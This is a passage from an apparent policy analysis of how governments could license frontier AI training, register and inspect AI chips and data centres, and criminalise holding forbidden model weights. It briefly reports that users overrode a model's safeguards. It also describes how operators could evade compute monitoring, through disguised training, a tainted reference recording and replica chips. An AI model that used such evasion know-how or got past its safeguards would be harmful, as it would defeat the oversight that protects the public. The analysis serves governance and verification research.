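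Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to one of these models for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The order sets no computing threshold, so the imagined firm could not tell from the size of its training run whether the order covered its model. Coverage would depend on a secret test of hacking ability, and the order would presumably not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

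Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department acted on reports that users could override the safeguards on Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. It told Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using the models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it switched the models off worldwide. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic never challenged them in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

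OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said that officials had asked for the limit. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a general release.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Lower-cost open models are exempt, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the text on 10 September.

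Since then the White House has relied on promises from AI companies. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

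### Licensing in fact

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed case that the United States already licenses frontier models. It concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps let the President set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the company may release it. OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own customers. HSF Kramer also doubts that the review is really voluntary, because a company that stays out risks sudden export controls.

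The administration responds that developers take part voluntarily. The executive order explicitly disclaims licensing, and officials present the review as a way to protect critical infrastructure without giving up the American lead in AI. The autumn commitment also leaves companies to regulate themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the commitment a positive step in many ways.

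The administration is right as a matter of law. A company that skipped the review would commit no offence, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. But a company with customers abroad can hardly ignore a department that can cut off those customers in 90 minutes, so the Center for American Progress seems to have the better argument about the *release* of the most capable models.

Its argument does not extend to training. Anthropic had already trained the model when the Commerce Department intervened, and it kept the weights throughout. A government enforcing a monopoly would have to refuse permission for training months earlier, before anyone knew what the model could do.

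The secrecy would also be a problem under a monopoly. In June, House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department what standards and evidence it had applied, according to Representative Liccardo's office. In August, five Democratic senators argued in a letter that a rigorous review process ultimately needs a statute with clear public standards (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). Developers facing prison for training above a limit would have an even stronger claim to know what the limit was.

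### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

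The imagined firm would have to run its chips for about two years to reach California's threshold. Even then, the state could not stop it from training. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes how the state deliberately chose to require disclosure rather than impose control or limit capability.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The legislature's original text would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois has also enacted a law, S.B. 315. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). States that already collect these documents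 have staff who can read them, which would help a future licensing office, but they have no experience of refusing developers permission.

### The European and Chinese systems

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission may therefore learn of a run before it starts, earlier than any American authority would.

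A developer that gives notice does not need the Commission's permission to proceed. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer may continue but must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment against theft. The Commission can restrict or recall the model later. To adapt this system to a monopoly, the EU would have to lower the threshold tenfold, require notice before every training run, and turn the notice into an application that officials must refuse.

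Chinese regulators can refuse to allow an AI service, but only if it is offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's security and file details with the authorities. The company tests the model on a bank of questions, including politically sensitive ones, and under the applicable standard the model is supposed to refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer. Provincial officials check the file and pass it to the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is formally a filing, but in practice a company cannot launch the service until the authorities accept the file. They had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025.

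These Chinese rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory in Shanghai could train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything. China has shown that a state can hold back hundreds of AI products until officials have checked them, though the checks mainly concern chatbots' output to users.

| Law or practice | Before training | Before release | After release | Can the authority refuse? |
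|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | No duty | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No duty | Not in law |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Not used | Possible | Used against Fable 5 | Yes, for foreign users |
| California, New York (from 2027) and Illinois | No permission needed | Published safety documents | Incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | Notice, if the developer expects to pass the threshold | Testing and risk reduction | Incident reports; possible restriction or recall | Not the training; it can restrict the model later |
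| Chinese filing rules | No duty | Security assessment and filing | Continuing duties on the service | Yes, for public services |

### Existing American powers

A president who wanted a training licence without a new statute would have to base it on existing laws. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concludes that these laws could not support a full system for tracking and licensing chips, training and release, though some could support parts of it.

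The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report on the training, security and testing of powerful models, but Trump later revoked the order. A similar order could require developers to tell a national authority which models they were training, but it could not forbid anything.

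Title I of the Act goes further by letting the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities". LawAI suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work. By the same logic, a president could allocate the chips to a single developer. LawAI calls such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop it. Congress must also keep renewing the Act, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

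Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. LawAI mentions agreements to pause or pace larger training runs. The leading American companies could perhaps also agree to leave all frontier training to an international developer. The agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign, and that company would then face little competition in the American market for frontier models.

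Export controls work faster, because the Commerce Department can notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Under the export rules, showing controlled software or technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If the department put frontier training methods on its control list, a laboratory would need licences for many of its foreign researchers. A team made up entirely of Americans working on American servers would need none, and the rules generally do not cover software published for anyone to use.

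The legal basis for the June restriction was also uncertain. In advisory opinions since 2009, the department had generally treated a foreign customer's use of software on an American server as a service, not an export of the software. A company would still find it hard to sue, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

Emergency powers are an even weaker basis for licensing frontier AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president might be able to use it to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips, but it would hardly cover an American firm training models for American customers. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling also made judges less likely to read the Act broadly.

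### Bills that come closer

Congress has begun to consider stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does.

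The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes closest to requiring a licence to train. It would let the department's AI testing centre make companies follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so officials could probably use the clause to cap the amount used in training runs.

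Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies more on outside verifiers. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covered any business that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended a developer's training by emergency order. The government could therefore have stopped a run in progress, as a monopoly requires, but a company could have started one without its permission.

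### A statute for one licensed operator

None of these bills reserves training for one body. A legislature that wanted to could start with this sentence: *no person may begin or continue training an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or knowingly supply computing for such training, unless that person is the licensed operator acting at a listed site.* The statute should count later training of the same model towards the total, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did for substantial modifications. Congress should apply the ban to everyone except the licensed operator, rather than list the companies it wants to stop, because the US Constitution forbids laws that punish named people without a trial.

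Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that a government could require separate licences for the computing cluster, the training and the release. The country that hosts the exclusive developer would need to require all three. The licences should list the sites, staff and contractors they cover and the security required, and they should expire unless the regulator renews them. They should also cover the organisation as a whole. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI developers as businesses, partly because rules based on a model's computing soon go out of date.

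Suspending the exclusive developer's license would halt all lawful frontier training in every member state, whereas a regulator with several licensees could suspend a careless one while the others continued. The regulator would therefore come under heavy pressure not to suspend the exclusive developer, even when something went wrong. The statute should also provide smaller penalties, such as closing one cluster or stopping one project.

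Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 H100-hours at nominal speed, which would cost roughly $560,000 at two dollars an hour. The law could require any cloud customer who buys more than that to declare the purpose, and require the provider to keep the records and stop the work when ordered. Many of these customers would only be running finished models, and they would have to file the declaration but would not need a licence.

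A long grace period would encourage companies to start large training runs before the deadline. Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. In that time, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall about fivefold at the rate the MIRI drafters estimate. A monopoly law should bring the ban and the power to stop runs into force immediately and leave the paperwork for later.

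If the ban takes effect on day ten of the imagined firm's 36-day run, the firm will have used about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and will already be over the limit. It has committed no crime, because the training was lawful until then, but it must stop. The partly trained model should go into sealed storage until the regulator decides whether the firm may keep it. The firm still owes about $5 million for the remaining 26 days, so the law might let it cancel the rental or use the chips for permitted work. Models finished before the ban need a separate rule, which would probably let people keep using them but limit further training.

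A stop order has to take effect at once, so the firm should get written reasons and a court hearing within days. Executive Order 14409 offers no such protection, since it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review for any restriction on a model. Under a monopoly, the judge would mainly decide factual disputes, such as whether two training runs were really one. The statute should also let outsiders ask a court to enforce the developer's licence conditions. Rival companies would have the expertise and motive to bring such cases.

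### An open licence or an exclusive one

An ordinary licence is easier to defend than an exclusive one because the regulator can base a refusal on something the applicant did badly. If the firm's security is poor, the regulator can say so, the firm can improve it, and a court can check whether the regulator treated other applicants the same way. With an exclusive licence, the regulator has no such reason for refusing other firms, so the government has to justify the whole policy each time, in its own courts and in trade disputes.

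Open licensing may in practice admit only a few companies. Smith warns that complicated requirements could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secret requirements could do the same, because mostly big companies got to see the White House framework. Supporters of a monopoly could reply that if only a few companies will ever qualify, a jointly governed laboratory at least gives other countries some say.

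The main reply from supporters of a monopoly, as in a trade dispute, is that more laboratories mean more racing and more places from which model weights can leak. A regulator that examines applicants one at a time would never have grounds to refuse a fifth good laboratory, even if five were too many. This argument is serious, but it supports a higher cap on licences at least as well as a cap of one. A government could, for example, auction two or three licences or award them by competition.

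Supporters have a weaker argument if they claim that the exclusive developer would be safer than a well-run company. Smith describes the science of evaluating AI models as still in its infancy. If the tests cannot show that a company's model is safe, they cannot show that the exclusive developer's model is safe either. A government defending the monopoly in court would have a stronger case if it presented evidence about racing and theft and explained why two laboratories would be much worse than one.

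## Registering and inspecting AI chips and data centres

To catch a firm that trains without a licence, the national authority has to find its chips. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a detailed scheme for this. Article V covers the chips a country already has, Article VI covers new chips, and Article VII covers what owners do with their chips.

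### Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft

Under Article V, each member must bring every "covered chip cluster" into a site it has declared to the treaty's technical body. A cluster is covered if its chips together have more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, have fast links between them or work on the same job.

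Members have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body has to approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

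Owners keep their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is if it accepts monitoring, but a university with 50 H100s in a basement would probably have to send them to a shared site and use them remotely.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic by the drafters' own estimates. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect finding the rest to take until the second year. A state that kept to this timetable would therefore break Article V. The drafters mention staged deadlines as an alternative, but worry that these would give states more chances to hide chips.

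Article VI requires monitors to follow each new AI chip from the factory to its installation at a declared site. Any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Most member states would have little of this work to do, because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them. Taiwan would find it difficult to sign a treaty because of its status, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

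Members could normally sell chips to one another, but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's unanimous consent, even between members, because a country could build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty.

Article VII requires continuous checks on how owners use the chips at declared sites. The technical body can use inspectors, cameras, power meters, controls built into the chips, and operators' declarations of their work. It can also rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If no combination of these methods gives enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off. Secret military sites may get lighter inspections.

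### Chips, time and the limit

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the draft starts to require approval, and two years to reach the 10^24 limit. The owner of an unregistered cluster this size could therefore easily pass the approval threshold without permission, though few people would wait two years to exceed the limit.

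The table shows how long clusters of other sizes would take at the same speed.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 4,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

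These speeds are about two and a half times what the imagined firm gets from its 4,000 chips. If the firm switched to efficient 8-bit training, its 36-day run would take less than 15 days and cross the 10^24 FLOP limit on the third day. An authority that discovered the run on day five could still stop it, but the firm would already have broken the limit.

The training limit also determines how small a cluster the register has to cover. If legislators want any unregistered cluster to need at least two years to reach the limit, they can exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 160 for 10^25, and 16,000 for 10^27. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists *A Narrow Path* with an outright ban at 10^27. That ban would be far easier to police than MIRI's at 10^24, but it would let companies use a thousand times as much computing,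 though they would need a licence for the larger runs.

Better algorithms, however, would let small clusters train more capable models. The MIRI drafters estimate that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 H100s could in two years match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP after about 80 days of training. Lowering the registration threshold to 8 H100s, which the drafters consider possible, would only double that time. This is partly why they also want to ban research into more efficient training.

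### Finding sites of different sizes

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off as much heat. It usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

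A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, though it might come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. But millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as 100 H100s.

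Sales records can be used to trace more chips to their owners than to the buildings that house them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. That would be enough for 250 clusters the size of the imagined firm's.

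The study concludes that sites are still mostly detectable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents but much harder to detect below that. It notes that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, while a determined operator might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The study leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

The imagined firm's chips draw about 4 megawatts, so satellites might well miss them. But the firm's own government, unlike a foreign satellite operator, can demand reports and sales records, question the technicians who install cooling systems, and enter buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using documents from data-centre suppliers, since these sites need many specialised parts besides chips. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for domestic searches down to about 100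 H100s, and mandatory reporting as useful even at 16. However, reporting at that size depends mostly on owners being honest, and those planning a crime are the least likely to report.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes mainly tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain has few companies, and advances in distributed training could let several modest sites train one model together. Tracking seems the better plan for chips sold after the law takes effect, but an authority may have only old invoices to trace chips that changed hands several times before then.

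Once a chip is registered, officials must check that it stays at its declared site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. This method is cheap, but it cannot track chips in a warehouse or on a lorry. Another method is to ask owners, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

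### Telling training from ordinary use

Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing the same amount to answer questions, because the computer must also work backwards to adjust the weights. In large training runs, thousands of chips also calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Both differences affect how much electricity the chips use.

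Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use of AI models and unrelated computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. They recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. When training was disguised in the hardest ways, which their software had not seen before, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also assumes that the operator cannot fake the readings. Preventing this would require more secure hardware.

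Those two studies relied on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that compared a chip's activity with a recording of permitted work and flagged any differences. The monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds. But it had a serious weakness. An operator who secretly trained a model while inspectors made the reference recording could prevent the monitor from detecting such training later, without setting off an alarm. The test used one chip and a very small model.

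A power meter on a whole building would be simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise they tried went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small experiment, training an equally good model with it took about 93 per cent more computing. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

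False alarms could overwhelm an authority that used sensors on individual chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 4,000 monitored chips would produce about 450 false alarms an hour. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to about one or two a day for every thousand sites by combining a day's readings from each building. A national office could investigate that many. Ordinary work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents, might still trigger the alarm.

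A registered company may lawfully train small models, and inspectors cannot easily tell from power readings whether a run will stop at 10^21 FLOP or continue to 10^24. The authority would therefore still need records that account for all the chip time. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking these records by rerunning a sample of jobs, but this requires a data centre that both inspectors and operator trust, which they call "a tall order".

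Network equipment could help to keep the records accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would pass on only hashes, short codes computed from the data, so inspectors could later check whether an operator had altered its records. Slower links between groups of chips would make hidden training harder, because chips exchange far more data in training than in answering questions. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment.

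*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that most plans for a halt depend on measures whose technology is still immature. The table gives a rough summary of each method.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | In use for exports | Needs many staff; owners can stage a visit |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10,000 H100s | In use | Small or disguised sites |
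| Sales records | Who bought the chips | Partly in use | Resale and forged documents |
| Response-time checks | Rough location of a working chip | Possible within about a year | Chips in storage or transit |
| Power sensors | Whether training is happening | Tests on single chips; simulations of buildings | False alarms; unknown size of run |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether work records are true | Research | Needs computers both sides trust |
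| Secure controls inside chips | Use and location at a distance | Two to five years, by the MIRI drafters' 2025 estimate | Older chips lack them |

### Chip, cloud and data-centre rules in 2026

The closest American equivalent to Article V's register covers exports. Foreign data centres with standing approval to receive controlled chips must keep an inventory and report on it twice a year. A company that buys chips for use in the United States has no such duty.

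The United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in January 2026 it began considering applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, has a small budget and old technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully fix these problems. They suggest that accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

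Congress has considered making chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on exported advanced chips. A training ban would also have to cover chips that stay in the country, which the bill left out.

Smuggling cases show how many chips can move before anyone stops them:

- In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of 400 Nvidia A100s to China. The authorities stopped two further shipments, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and of 50 H200s.
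- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At the MIRI drafters' 2025 price, that is about 5,000 chips, more than the imagined firm rents.
- In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

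Avellar and Grunewald report that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Such replicas could also fool an inspector at a domestic site who only counts boxes and reads labels, so the national law should let inspectors switch machines on and test them. The prosecutions cannot show how much smuggling succeeded, but Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

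Rules for cloud providers are weaker. American export controls generally apply to the chips, not to renting time on them, although the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those training certain large models, but President Trump later revoked the order behind the reporting rule. In May 2025 the department warned providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer is training a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

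A ban on frontier training would have to cover domestic customers as well. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses identity checks, record keeping, classification of customers' work and accounts of how much computing they use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests giving auditors detailed but anonymous usage reports from the largest data centres, and later adding inspections to check the reports. Governments could refuse large stocks of new chips to companies that did not cooperate, though this would matter less to a company that already had 4,000 chips.

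The European Union has a partial list of sites to start from. Data centres whose computers need at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 500 H100s, must report their energy and water use each year. Operators don't have to say which chips they have or what they do with them.

In the United States, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop upgrades to AI data centres as well as new construction. Under the text that the U.S. Senate published, a site or a group of connected sites under common control qualifies as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also qualifies if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

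The imagined firm's site, at about 4 megawatts, would be covered only if its work counted as "at scale". A training law should instead define which sites it covers by their number of chips. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, noise and wages, among other things, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the models trained, so a training authority would have to add both to the requirements.

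The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. To be comparable, a country's laws would have to cover workers' share of AI profits and consumers' electricity bills as well as safety. Japan could therefore ban frontier training as the treaty required and still lose its supply of American chips.

### When inspectors would need a warrant

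The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace-safety inspector tried to enter the private areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour.

But the Court made such warrants easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting a random tenth of registered sites each year, even without evidence against that business. Congress has already authorised similar warrants for chemical inspections.

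Inspectors don't need a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection that found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard. Warrantless inspections must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary for the regulations to work. The statute must also tell owners to expect inspections and limit when and where officials may look.

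It is uncertain whether AI data centres would qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The majority said that hotels were not closely regulated and that the Court had recognised only four industries that were: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. A data centre that mostly handles email and payroll seems more similar to a hotel than to any of those four.

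The government's best precedent for inspecting without a warrant is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld such inspections of mines. The Court observed that a new industry can be inspected this way without a long history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example. Congress could strengthen the comparison with nuclear power by licensing large AI clusters separately from other data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that federal inspectors already work permanently at nuclear power stations and must be present when slaughterhouses operate. A court would probably accept permanent inspectors at a few licensed clusters more readily than surprise visits to every building with 17 or more H100 chips. The statute should still provide for quick warrants in case a court requires them.

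At an unregistered site, officials would mainly be looking for evidence of a crime, so they would normally need an ordinary search warrant, based on probable cause. A high electricity bill alone would probably not be enough, but the bill together with delivery records and an employee's statement might be. The MIRI draft requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to hold a challenge inspection. If an American judge took two days or refused the warrant, the United States would be in breach.

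Officials need less permission to observe a site from outside than to enter it. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from an aeroplane. It suggested that using more sophisticated equipment, such as satellites, might require one. That possible requirement is probably less of an obstacle now that the public can buy satellite images.

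*Patel* supports letting a company challenge a demand for documents before it faces a penalty. The imagined firm's provider could therefore ask a judge to review a demand for its logs. A challenge might take longer than the training run, so the statute should require the provider to preserve the logs in the meantime. The *Patel* majority similarly said that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel register until a hearing.

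Customers may have rights of their own in records that a provider holds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone-location history from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States*, which reached the Court in 2026, concerns a warrant that required Google to search its location records for every phone near a robbed bank. The police had no suspect, so the search included people who had done nothing wrong.

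An order for details of every cloud customer who used more than 278,000 chip-hours would also cover innocent people. But it would reveal much less about them than a record of their movements, and most of the customers would be companies. Congress would further reduce the risk to privacy by making providers report only large totals and requiring officials to get a warrant before seeing what a particular customer had run.

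### Trade secrets and customers' data

The MIRI draft lets inspectors see training code and data under supervision, with a log of everyone who has access. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data, but these rules would not stop an expert from remembering a useful method. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. Congress would have to extend that rule to foreign inspectors or, if they had diplomatic immunity, make their own governments promise to prosecute them.

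The sensor readings that Rahman and Tajdari used include no weights, training data or customer messages. But they cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, so a company could reasonably object if detailed recordings left its building. The law could require a sealed computer on the site to analyse the recordings and send out only alarms, with the raw data kept for a court.

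Customers' data needs similar care. Federal law lets officials use a subpoena to get a cloud customer's name, payment details and times of use, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of stored files. That division would suit a training authority, which could start with the records of who used the chips and for how long.

Rerunning a job is more intrusive, because inspectors need the original inputs. For a hospital's chatbot, those inputs would include patients' questions. If the authority reran only jobs without personal data, an operator who knew this could hide forbidden work among the rest. The authority would do better to rerun jobs of either kind on computers inside the data centre and let inspectors see only whether the results matched.

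## Crimes of holding or sharing model weights

Inspectors who stop the imagined firm on day 20 of its 36-day run may still be too late, because developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training. By then the partly trained model has used about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the limit, and an engineer can carry a copy out of the building on a portable drive. If the law forbids only training, whoever receives the drive can legally run the model, sell access to it or publish it. A company could also download a model trained in a country outside the treaty.

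### Why possession is harder to police than training

Copying a model takes far less equipment than training it. The firm's full training run would produce about 200 billion weights, by a common rule of thumb for matching a model's size to its training data. At two bytes per weight, the file would be 400 gigabytes, which anyone with a one-gigabit connection could copy in under an hour. A single server with eight H100s could then run the model, and two H100s could run a compressed version. MIRI's chip register starts above 16 H100s, so it would not list the owner of that server.

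Training leaves traces that officials can look for, but a stored copy of the weights uses no power, and copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Police would usually need a tip and a search warrant to find the copy. Even if they seized the drive, they might struggle to prove that the model was illegal, because a file of weights need not contain any record of how much computing went into it. Experts can estimate that amount from the model's size and abilities, though an efficient training method might make a lawful model look like a forbidden one.

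### Four separate offences

A statute should treat making, possessing, hosting and distributing forbidden weights as separate crimes. An engineer who trains such a model, a student who downloads it and a company that stores the student's files know very different things. The table shows one way to draft the offences.

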